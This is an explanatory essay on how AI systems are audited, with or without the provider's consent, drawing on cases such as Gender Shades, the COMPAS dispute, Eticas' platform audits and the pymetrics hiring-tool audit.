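# Cooperative, participatory and adversarial audits of AI systems

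## What distinguishes the three kinds of audit

An audit of an AI system systematically checks the system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated claim, expectation or standard. Finance, food safety and health care have long relied on audits. AI audits are much more recent, and now cover software that screens job applicants, scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, formulas that set a driver's pay, and large language models.

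Writers usually distinguish three kinds of audit. In a cooperative audit, outsiders examine the system with the provider's agreement, using access the provider grants. In an adversarial audit, they examine it without the provider's permission or help. In a participatory audit, people without AI expertise, especially those the system affects, help decide what to test, do the testing or judge the results.

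The provider is the company or public body that makes or runs the system. Sometimes two organisations share this role, as when one firm builds a hiring tool and an employer uses it. The auditor may be an academic, a journalist, a consulting firm, a regulator or a campaign group. The affected people include users, who work with the system's output, and decision subjects, the people the system makes or informs decisions about. When a nurse reads a patient's risk score, the nurse is a user and the patient is a decision subject.

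### What counts as an audit

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a definition much like the one above from *Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026). *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is stricter. It requires the auditor to work separately from the team that engineered the system, though both may belong to the same company. The target must be a concrete, named thing, so a paper about fairness in the abstract does not qualify. The purpose must be accountability, meaning that the result should inform some judgement with consequences for the system.

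Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) take a much narrower view in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. Their firm, BABL AI, carries out audits under New York City's hiring law. They want AI audits to resemble financial ones, with public criteria, trained auditors and a verdict of pass or fail, and they hold that scrutiny by outsiders without adequate access is not conventionally an audit. Such outsiders are indeed badly placed to certify that a company complies with a law. But this definition would exclude most adversarial audits, and Lam and colleagues themselves note that the literature treats journalists' investigations as exemplary audits, even though the journalists seldom use the word. The wider definition is better for comparing what invited and uninvited auditors find, because it includes both.

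Under any definition, an audit needs a standard, which can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a number. Two numbers are common in audits of hiring tools, and one example illustrates both. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women.

- The selection-rate gap, also called the demographic-parity gap, is the difference between the two rates: 50% − 40% = 10 percentage points.
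- The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher: 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

The four-fifths rule of thumb, from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, flags ratios under 0.8. This tool narrowly passes, but if it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78.

The two measures can disagree about which of two tools is worse. A stricter tool that selects 10 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women has a gap of only 5 points, half that of the first tool, but its impact ratio is 0.5. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) points out that both measures also change with the cut-off score, so an auditor has to say which cut-off the figures are for. Neither measure accounts for mistakes. A tool could select men and women at identical rates while turning away the most capable women.

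### Consent and participation are separate questions

Cooperative and adversarial audits differ in whether the provider consents. Participatory audits are those in which the affected people have a say, so an audit can be participatory and also either cooperative or adversarial.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) divides outside audits into consensual ones, which the organisation using the algorithm has invited, and non-consensual ones, which are also called "adversarial". The label refers only to the lack of permission, so an adversarial auditor may be polite, and the provider may know about the audit. The term causes some confusion because machine-learning researchers also call an input adversarial if someone has crafted it to make a model fail. Auditors who have the provider's permission use such inputs too.

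Having a say is more a matter of degree. Birhane and colleagues break an audit into stages: discovering possible harms, choosing the standard, analysing performance, and communicating the results. Affected people could take part in any of these. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, emphasise the choice of standard. They use a definition under which an audit is participatory when it holds the system to standards set by those who experience its effects rather than by experts. Practice often falls short of that. *FairFare* (2025), which describes a tool for collecting ride-hailing drivers' pay records, criticises participatory audits for concentrating on discovering harms while giving participants little control over design and execution.

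Data donation, in which users give auditors the records of their own dealings with a system, is a borderline case. If a driver only supplies a file of past trips as evidence, the researchers still decide what to look for and how to interpret the results, so the audit is not participatory. In the most participatory form, the community-led audit, an organised group of affected people sets the aims.

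Since the two questions are independent, there are four possible combinations, and real audits occupy all of them:

- With consent and without a say for job applicants, Wilson and colleagues checked the hiring-software company pymetrics against its own fairness claims.
- With consent and with a say, 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents examined two tools in workshops that the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes. One was SPARRA, which NHS Scotland uses to predict who is likely to need hospital treatment in the coming year. According to Responsible AI UK, the bodies that developed SPARRA are involved in the project.
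- With neither, the news organisation ProPublica analysed the reoffending scores sold by a company called Northpointe. It found, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recounts, that the scores wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.
- Without consent but with a say, Binns and colleagues studied Uber's pay together with drivers and union organisers.

| | Affected people have no say | Affected people have a say |
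|---|---|---|
| **Provider consents** | pymetrics' hiring tool (Wilson and colleagues) | SPARRA, NHS Scotland's hospital-risk tool (University of Glasgow) |
| **Provider does not consent** | Northpointe's reoffending scores (ProPublica) | Uber's pay algorithm (Binns and colleagues) |

The SPARRA example is the weakest fit because its co-design workshops covered the early stages of an audit but did not fully test SPARRA's predictions. Participants named possible impacts, discussed how to measure them and suggested what auditing tools should look like. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, found that participants were good at naming impacts but needed help with measuring them.

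In some studies the consent question hardly arises. Rezk and colleagues had 21 people audit a search engine that the researchers had built from existing ranking models, so there was no outside provider to give or refuse consent.

### Why "internal", "external" and "third-party" mislead

Much of the literature instead sorts audits by the auditor's formal tie to the provider, but papers use different words for the same ties. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract internal, even an outside firm. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call such a firm external and reserve "third-party" for auditors the provider has not hired, such as journalists and regulators. *Who Audits the Auditors?* divides audits into first-, second- and third-party. For Lam and colleagues, the classification depends on whether strong safeguards against conflicts of interest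 are in place. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) uses a separate term, "cooperative", for audits in which insiders and outsiders work together.

| | Provider's own staff | Outsider under contract | Outsider without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
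| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| Lam and colleagues | internal | external with safeguards, otherwise internal | external, if given access |
| *An External Stability Audit Framework* | internal | cooperative | external |

These schemes can classify the same auditor in opposite ways. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo a yearly audit by what the law calls an independent auditor. Cen and Alur list that auditor as external, while Birhane and colleagues name it as a typical internal one. Usage can be inconsistent even within a single paper. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes the yearly bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools as third-party audits, although an auditor hired by the employer or vendor would be second-party by the paper's own definitions.

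Different papers use "external" for different people, so a reader who overlooks this can draw the wrong lesson from two reasonable statements. Birhane and colleagues observe that external auditors struggle to get the information they need, while Lam and colleagues say that an external audit requires formal access to the system. The label "third-party" also carries prestige because it sounds independent. When pymetrics marketed its audit under that name, many researchers objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

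Wilson and colleagues coined "cooperative audit" for their work. They were not employees, so "internal" did not fit, but they had seen source code and documents that outsiders do not ordinarily see. The near-synonym "collaborative audit" is more ambiguous. Rezk and colleagues use "collaborative" as the opposite of adversarial, while Lam and colleagues use it for an outside team that lacks safeguards against conflicts of interest. It can also mean that several auditors pool their work, with or without the provider's approval.

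### What the auditor can reach

The auditor's access to the system is a further issue. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrow most of their vocabulary from software testing.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. For a hiring tool, that means submitting CVs and reading the scores. White-box access lets an auditor inspect source code, internal computations or the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access covers many levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind a language model's choice of the next word. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto" white-box arrangement, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

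Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, documents, the results of internal tests, and staff who can answer questions. Casper and colleagues also include source code, while Diakopoulos counts it as white-box access. They probably differ because they have different systems in mind. The code of a handwritten welfare formula is the system itself, whereas a neural network's code mostly sets up the training, and what the model has learned is in its parameters.

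Auditors often get deep access to a system when the developer consents and only black-box access when it does not, and the level of access limits what they can establish. But consent does not guarantee deep access. At the start of 2024, Casper and colleagues reported that AI developers who had voluntarily let in outside auditors had, as far as was publicly known, given them only black-box access and a few summary documents. Auditors can also sometimes see more than a system's outputs without the developer's consent. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published the parameters and study its internals, and the drivers in the Uber study used data protection law to obtain records from the company's internal systems.

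### Two hard cases

Some providers pay the public to find faults. In 2021, after users had noticed bias in how Twitter cropped photographs, the company published its cropping code and model. It then offered cash prizes at DEF CON, a hacker convention, for demonstrating bias or potential harm. *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats this as an example of a company enlisting the public.

Twitter clearly consented, since it agreed to the testing and opened up the code. The users who first noticed the problem had no such invitation, so consent applies to a particular audit and not permanently to a system. Participation is harder to judge. An open competition lets affected people enter, but that alone doesn't give them a say in the audit. If the entrants are all skilled programmers, the result is a cooperative audit with many auditors. It is also participatory if people without that background take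 part and choose which harms to pursue. The Eticas Foundation doubts that this happens much. It argues that bounty challenges shift the burden of auditing onto individual users, who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case, and that they create a barrier for communities historically excluded from digital access. A single entry also may not count as an audit. One badly cropped photograph isn't enough, but testing a few hundred photographs against the expectation that the software treats faces alike would qualify.

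A review that a court orders a provider to admit belongs with the audits done without consent. A reasonable test of consent is whether the provider could have turned the auditor away, and here it could not. "Adversarial" is still an odd name for such a review, which can look cooperative because the provider hands over documents and its engineers answer questions. Its distinguishing feature is compelled access, meaning access that a law or court obliges the provider to give.

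Laws that require a provider to commission an audit are a milder case. A company covered by New York's hiring law must have a bias audit, but if it picks the auditor and agrees the terms, the work is closer to a cooperative audit, though perhaps a reluctant one. Regulators' investigations are closer to the court order. DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, notes that many regulators already have powers to audit algorithms when they investigate. In one of its examples, the Australian competition authority inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

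## Audits done without the provider's permission

Most adversarial auditors cannot force a provider to hand over documents, as a court can, so they work with what anyone can reach: a website or app, official records, and people who have dealt with the system.

### How an outsider tests a closed system

The work usually takes five steps:

1. Choose a suspected harm, in a system that offers some way in. The suspicion may come from earlier research, a news story or complaints from the people affected.
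2. Build inputs to feed into the system, or gather outputs it has already produced.
3. Compare the results for different groups.
4. Look for other explanations of any difference, and test them.
5. Publish the findings together with the method, so that other people can repeat the test.

Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) divides an audit into nine steps, six of which come before the auditor collects any data. The planning includes checking whether the law and the website's terms of service allow the test, and finding allies among the people affected.

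Eticas, a Barcelona firm, audited VioGén, software that Spanish police use to estimate how much danger a woman faces after she reports gender violence. The score determines what protection she gets. Eticas first asked the interior ministry for information and proposed an audit with its cooperation, but the ministry did not act on the request. Without the ministry's database, the firm compared the software's scores with a public record of homicides that included women killed by their partners. It also hired a representative of the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors, to carry out interviews. The fieldwork covered 31 women who had been through the system.

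Eticas reported that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it, and that officers raised the software's score in 5% of cases. The homicide record could show cases where the software had underestimated the danger to a woman, but not how often it overestimated the danger, because women who came to no harm do not appear in the record.

### Scraping, matched inputs and simulated users

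The usual names for outside testing methods come from *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 conference paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (not the UK regulators' discussion paper of the same title). Sandvig and colleagues borrowed the idea from studies of racial discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed audit studies to detect discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha. In the best-known of these studies, described by Cen and Alur in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

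Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms and described five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what they saw or record it. A scraping audit sends a platform repeated queries, a sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users, and a crowdsourced audit hires real people to do the testing. They expected to learn little from reading code, since discrimination is unlikely to be written into any single line and the algorithm's behaviour often depends on the data. They preferred crowdsourcing, partly because a person following a script was less likely to break US computer-misuse law than a program imitating a person.

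Scraping can collect many outputs with little effort. Eticas used it on YouTube to collect the thumbnails of the 100 videos recommended for the word "migrants", with its apparent location set first to Canada and then to the UK. But an auditor who only collects outputs, without changing anything in a controlled way, can't be sure what caused them. Eticas's audit of ride-hailing apps in Spain had this problem. Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to 'adversarial' algorithmic auditing* reports that the audit concluded that the pricing algorithms of Uber, Cabify and Bolt appeared to collude on some important routes. Cabify replied that it sets its prices independently and that Spain's competition authority had confirmed this in 2020. Prices that rise and fall together could indicate collusion, but they would also do this if the three companies were responding separately to the same rush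 hour.

Auditors can identify causes better with matched inputs, which are pairs that are identical except for one feature. Any consistent difference in the output must come from that feature. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used this method in a 2013 study of Google searches, varying the names she searched for. She found that ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. The test showed that the name affected the ads, but not whether advertisers had chosen those names or Google's software had learned from which ads people clicked. The method also requires a system that accepts inputs from outsiders, so auditors can't use it on most software in courts and welfare offices.

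Auditors can use fake accounts, called sock puppets, to test systems that respond to a user's history. For its audit of TikTok, Eticas trained nine accounts to represent users with positive, negative or neutral attitudes to migration, based in US cities that leaned Democratic, Republican or neither. A bot watched, liked and shared videos to match each user's attitude. Between 8 October and 1 December 2022, around the midterm elections, the auditors repeatedly saved the first 20 videos that TikTok recommended to each account, 1,620 in all. The recommendations differed little between accounts and included almost no political discussion of migration.

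Earlier investigations by the Wall Street Journal and NewsGuard had found that TikTok picked up users' interests within two hours. Eticas suggested that the company had since reduced personalisation. That may be right, but the bot used TikTok in a web browser, while most people use the phone app. Eticas also warns that a platform may spot fake accounts and treat them differently. When sock puppets all see the same thing, the auditor can't easily tell whether the system is neutral or has detected that the accounts are fake.

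Outsiders have mostly used these methods on the large consumer platforms. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, including 25 of search engines and 12 of advertising systems. The most common concern was distortion of what people see (29 audits), followed by discrimination (21).

### *Gender Shades*

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), the model for many later audits, tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold such software as an online service, so the researchers could submit photographs without asking the companies to take part.

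They suspected that the software worked worse on women with dark skin, and that existing test sets hid this. In two widely used sets, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. They therefore built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the lower three types lighter and the upper three darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through the three services, with these error rates:

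| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Companies that published only their overall accuracy could have advertised figures of 88% to 94%. Splitting the results by only gender or only skin type would also have understated the problem. Face++ made very few errors on darker-skinned men, so almost all its errors on darker-skinned people were on women.

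Differences in photo quality could also have explained the errors, since the European parliaments tended to post sharper pictures with steadier poses than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose pictures were of high and consistent quality and whose parliament had the widest range of skin types. The three services' error rates for darker women there were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, while Microsoft's service made no mistakes on anyone else.

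This rules out image quality as the main explanation, but it does not prove that skin colour itself confused the software. The researchers, who could not see the companies' training data, noted that darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in it. This uncertainty about the cause does not weaken the finding for a customer deciding whether to buy the software, but it matters more to an engineer trying to fix it. Because the test depends only on a fixed set of photographs, researchers were able to repeat it on later versions of the software.

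### The dispute over COMPAS

*Gender Shades* had an easy standard to apply, since everyone agrees that the software should be accurate for all groups. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, Northpointe's score for predicting reoffending, led to an argument about what the standard should be.

ProPublica's journalists could not feed made-up defendants into COMPAS, so they gathered its past outputs. As *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4% were matched wrongly. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted any score above "low" (1 to 4) as a prediction of reoffending. They then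 looked at whether police had arrested the person for a new crime within two years. The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

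ProPublica stressed the first two rows and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, now called Equivant, pointed to figures like those in the third. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the journalists' statistics ignored the difference in reoffending rates between Black and white defendants. It considered the scores fair because a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups.

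Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B will reoffend, and a tool catches 60% of the future reoffenders in each group. It flags 50 people in group A, 30 of them correctly, and 40 in group B, 24 of them correctly. The tool is equally reliable for both groups in the vendor's sense, because 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend (40%), and only 16 of the 60 in group B (27%).

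Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a tool's positive predictive value is the same for two groups but their reoffending rates differ, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe therefore could not have equalised the error rates without giving up equal predictive value. Some critics said ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk" was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance in error rates at a higher cut-off.

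A judge who reads a score wants to know how likely this defendant is to reoffend, which is what the vendor's measure addresses. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, which is what ProPublica measured. The arithmetic doesn't settle which measure should count. Chouldechova showed that the chance of a wrong label has practical consequences wherever a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a high score meant two extra years in custody, the 21-point gap in false positive rates would keep Black defendants who never reoffend in custody about five months longer, on average, than their white counterparts. That is a strong reason not to accept equal predictive value as proof of fairness. The reoffending rate, p, is also in doubt because the data record arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, policing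 accounts for some of the recorded difference in reoffending.

ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to find mistakes in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had dropped people they could not follow for a full two years only if those people had not reoffended, and so had wrongly kept 998 reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values. But the correction hardly affects ProPublica's central finding, because the false positive rate counts only people who did not reoffend and so stays the same, and the false negative rate barely changes.

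ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending. This result is less certain because it depends on assumptions about how the formula treats age and criminal history, and Northpointe gave ProPublica only an outline of the formula. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to infer parts of the formula from public data, with results that contradict some of ProPublica's claims about what it contains. The comparison of error rates does not depend on assumptions about the formula, since it uses only scores and outcomes.

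### Buying fake engagement to test social media

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence pays commercial sellers for fake engagement on social media and observes how well the platforms detect and remove it. Because the auditors buy the fake engagement themselves, they avoid the kind of dispute that COMPAS auditors had over who counted as a reoffender. The 2025 experiment, published on 30 January 2026, was the sixth since 2019, according to Small Wars Journal's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026).

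The researchers reported fake accounts to the platforms and checked five weeks later which ones were gone. According to PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, Facebook had removed 25% of the reported accounts, Bluesky 23%, YouTube about 8%, TikTok 7%, Instagram 5%, X 2.5% and the Russian network VKontakte 2%. Ten euros bought about 156,000 views on X.

A platform can hardly reply that the accounts were genuine, because the researchers paid sellers for the fakes. But the removal rates don't show whether software missed the accounts, staff ignored the reports or the company chose not to act. The ranking also warrants caution. In a report on one round of these experiments, NATO StratCom COE credited X with removing about half of the fake accounts and interactions it had identified, so X's 2.5% may reflect the particular round or measure.

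### Objections to auditing without permission

Outside testing can be legally risky. Websites' terms of service often forbid automated data collection and fake accounts, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In 2014 it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised. A lawyer advised one member of Sandvig's team that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Some scholarly associations also said that researchers must follow the terms, which made results hard to publish.

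Auditors in the United States now face less criminal risk. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal district court concluded that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A company can still sue for breach of contract, and other countries have their own laws.

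A provider can also close the auditor's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Such a promise would help, but auditors would still depend partly on the provider's goodwill unless the protection were written into law.

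Audit studies also raise an ethical objection because they deceive people and take up their time without consent. Sandvig and colleagues accept this only when the question is important. As a warning, they cite a 2001 case in which a Columbia University professor sent restaurants false complaints of food poisoning to study customer service, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued. Testing software doesn't take up a person's time in the same way, but fake accounts can still affect real users, for example by pushing a video up the recommendations.

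The complaint about small samples applies to some audits but not others. *Gender Shades* included only about 270 darker-skinned women, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points. Nine TikTok accounts, however, are weak evidence that a platform treats everyone alike. Results also go out of date as providers change their systems, and the best remedy is to repeat the audit. Science Feedback (2026) measured misinformation on large platforms a second time and again found that many accounts that repeatedly spread misleading content appeared to be earning money from it.

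The most serious limitation is that outsiders seldom learn why a system behaves as it does. Cen and Alur point out that tests of inputs and outputs can't reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and may not provide the evidence a legal claim needs. Providers take advantage of this when they respond to audits. Cabify attacked the rigour of the ride-hailing audit. When an audit reported on how YouTube's recommendations portray migrants, YouTube responded by describing its hate-speech policy. Eticas told Computer Weekly that it usually contacts companies before an audit but rarely gets a reply, and that no company has offered to open its code afterwards.

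That last experience is also the best argument for adversarial audits. Any other outside audit needs the provider's agreement or a legal power that few people have, and providers with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. An adversarial auditor can choose the question and publish the answer without anyone's permission. Eticas says that the aim is to identify problems and prompt developers and regulators to look further, and does not claim that such an audit is a full assessment. A well-supported finding of harm can stand even if the auditor has seen only a small part of the system, but a finding of no harm deserves much less confidence because a fault may lie in a part the auditor could not reach.

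Outsiders can test a system only if it leaves some public trace, and only once it is in use, when it may already have hurt people. Even a public-facing system can be hard to test. Zurich Seguros, an insurer in Spain, offers life-insurance quotes through an assistant that analyses the customer's face and works only with a live person in front of the camera. Eticas therefore could not use a script or a set of photographs to find out whether the assistant treats people with Down syndrome fairly. It first had to persuade an organisation that works with people with Down syndrome to help, then design a test with 40 volunteers, half of whom had the condition.

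## Audits done with the provider's consent

A provider that agrees to an audit can give the auditors its code, its data and time with its staff, but it can also negotiate what they examine. Wilson and colleagues' summer 2020 audit of pymetrics is a good case for studying both, because the auditors published their contract as well as their results.

Pymetrics sells employers a way to screen job applicants before interviews. Applicants play twelve short online games, adapted from psychological studies, which supposedly measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, 50 to 100 of the employer's best-performing staff play the same games. A pymetrics data scientist then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a general sample of past players, and the model scores applicants by how closely their play resembles the staff's. By default, applicants above the 50th percentile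 count as "recommended" and those above the 70th as "highly recommended".

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on roughly 10,000 past players who have stated their gender and ethnicity. The company claimed it released a model only if the impact ratio was at least 0.8 at both cut-offs, and that otherwise it looked for a fairer model or gave up. The auditors set out to check this claim.

### What the two sides agreed

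Northeastern University, where the auditors worked, signed a contract with pymetrics in March 2020. The company agreed to pay $104,465 in three instalments, as a research grant to the university rather than a fee to the auditors. The last instalment was due within 30 days of the end of the project, and the report within 60. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues write in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, that they had all the money before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold it over a bad result. Auditors who are paid early can still have other reasons to please a client. The team had considered working for free, but thought this would set a precedent that shut out auditors without other funding and would exploit its graduate students.

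The contract gave pymetrics 30 days to read anything the auditors planned to publish. During that time it could ask them to remove proprietary information, and it could delay publication by another 30 days to apply for a patent. It could not otherwise edit or block the report. If the findings were bad, the company could start fixing the problems and have the report describe the fixes. The auditors had to keep the source code, data and internal manuals confidential. Under pymetrics' *Non-Competition Agreement*, Wilson also promised not to take a job with a competitor for six months if the job would draw on the company's secrets, but could still consult on algorithmic fairness.

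The contract gave pymetrics a redaction right, which lets a provider remove information from an auditor's published report. The company used it to remove the section on how it trains its models, although a less detailed account appears in the academic paper that the auditors later wrote with pymetrics employees. The rest of the report is on Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page, together with the contract, work plan, budget and non-compete agreement. Readers can therefore check the auditors' account of their independence, which few paid audits allow.

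Pymetrics knew more about the coming tests than the report suggests. The auditors say that they kept their tests secret and didn't explain why they needed technical help. But the work plan, which pymetrics had signed, already described one of the main tests, which was to feed the system artificial training data drawn entirely from white men. The company probably gained little from knowing this, since the auditors could read the code and see how it handled such data.

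The contract also defined a fair system as one in which every model ready for release had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for gender and racial groups, and pymetrics never released a model that it could not bring up to that level. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, the choice of groups or the practice of testing models only after training them. They also agreed not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They chose on their own to leave out other matters, including whether the games predict job performance and whether the company's yearly checks on models already in use worked.

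### What the auditors found

The auditors received eight notebooks, the files in which pymetrics data scientists build a model step by step. One was blank, and seven came from completed client projects. Only one of the seven included all its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

The auditors began by reading the code to see whether it calculated the impact ratio correctly. It did, for seven groups: men, women, and players who were Asian, Black, Hispanic, white or of two or more ethnicities. All but one of the notebooks used the same code, and pymetrics had changed the other extensively at a client's request. Clients could even ask the company to replace the four-fifths rule with another, so the auditors limited their conclusions to the standard version.

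Next they asked whether the models learned from applicants' gender or ethnicity. The training data contained neither, nor any obvious stand-in such as a postcode. A model could still pick up on group differences indirectly, because between 30% and 47% of the games' 64 measurements, depending on the statistical test, differed significantly between men and women. Leaving gender out of the training data therefore doesn't guarantee similar selection rates, so the check on the finished model has to ensure them.

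To find out whether anyone could get around the fairness test, the auditors posed as a dishonest employer and made up training data. Such an employer might submit data from white men only, or have one person play the games 50 times and present the results as coming from 50 people. Every route through the code still led to the fairness test. The system either failed to produce a model that passed or produced one that met the four-fifths rule despite the skewed data. The auditors tried only what a client could do, although a pymetrics employee had more power over the system.

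Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which the data scientist had to complete and a second data scientist had to review. The auditors thought this gave reasonable protection against carelessness, and noted that two people would have to conspire to release a biased model on purpose. That seems right, but it is a judgement about the procedure's design, and the auditors did not measure how often reviewers caught or missed mistakes.

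The last question was whether the way pymetrics prepared its data could make the fairness test misleading. When players skipped a game or part of one, the company filled each gap with the median, the middle value among all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, so their records contained more filled-in values. If these values made Black players look more like everyone else than they were, a biased model might pass the test.

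The auditors tested this in two steps:

1. They took the 8,120 players with complete records, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values, and filled the gaps by seven different methods. They then compared the results with the true values. The median did worst.
2. They took the model that pymetrics had chosen for the client and repeated its fairness test, filling the gaps by each of the other methods. The model still passed, even with a cut-off as strict as the 80th percentile.

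The company's method was poor, but it had not produced a false pass, at least for this client. The auditors also trained new models using the better methods. One was fairer at a strict cut-off but recognised only 68% of the employer's chosen staff, against 75% for the original. Another was about as fair as the original and recognised 77%. Wilson and colleagues left these results out of the paper they wrote with pymetrics employees, which says that they found no alternative that beat the original on fairness or predictive performance. The differences are small, and the paper states that the company did not alter any results, but the paper is still slightly more favourable to the company than the auditors' own report.

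The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. They assumed the company had given them the real code, and afterwards watched a data scientist build and release a model to confirm that the process was the same. They could not directly check whether the about 10,000 players used in the fairness test resembled the applicants for a given job, so they had to rely partly on an internal pymetrics study, which found that people's willingness to state their gender and ethnicity did not depend on which group they belonged to.

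### Questions the audit left open

The most obvious gap is that the audit did not establish whether the games identify good employees. With enough applicants, a tool that tossed a coin for each one would easily pass the four-fifths test but would be useless. Wilson said in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that he was not a cognitive scientist and did not feel entirely qualified to judge the games. The company had shown the auditors confidential results from its own validation studies, and the auditors urged the company to publish them. Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, told HR Brew that a validation study was under review.

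The omission matters for fairness too. If the games don't predict performance, the company is turning people away for no good reason, even if it does so at equal rates. Brookings, a US think tank, says bias can enter hiring through models that predict performance reviews or salary. A pymetrics model is trained on staff whom the employer rates highly, so it may reproduce the employer's prejudices, and the fairness test catches these only if they produce a gap between the seven groups. In *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021) propose a wider audit that would bring out the assumptions that justify using a hiring tool at all.

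Audits that compare selection rates by gender and by race separately can also miss disparities between combinations of the two. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white women and 60 of 100 Black men, but only 40 of 100 Black women and 40 of 100 white men. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the gender and race comparisons both give an impact ratio of 1, even though Black women are selected at two-thirds the rate of white women.

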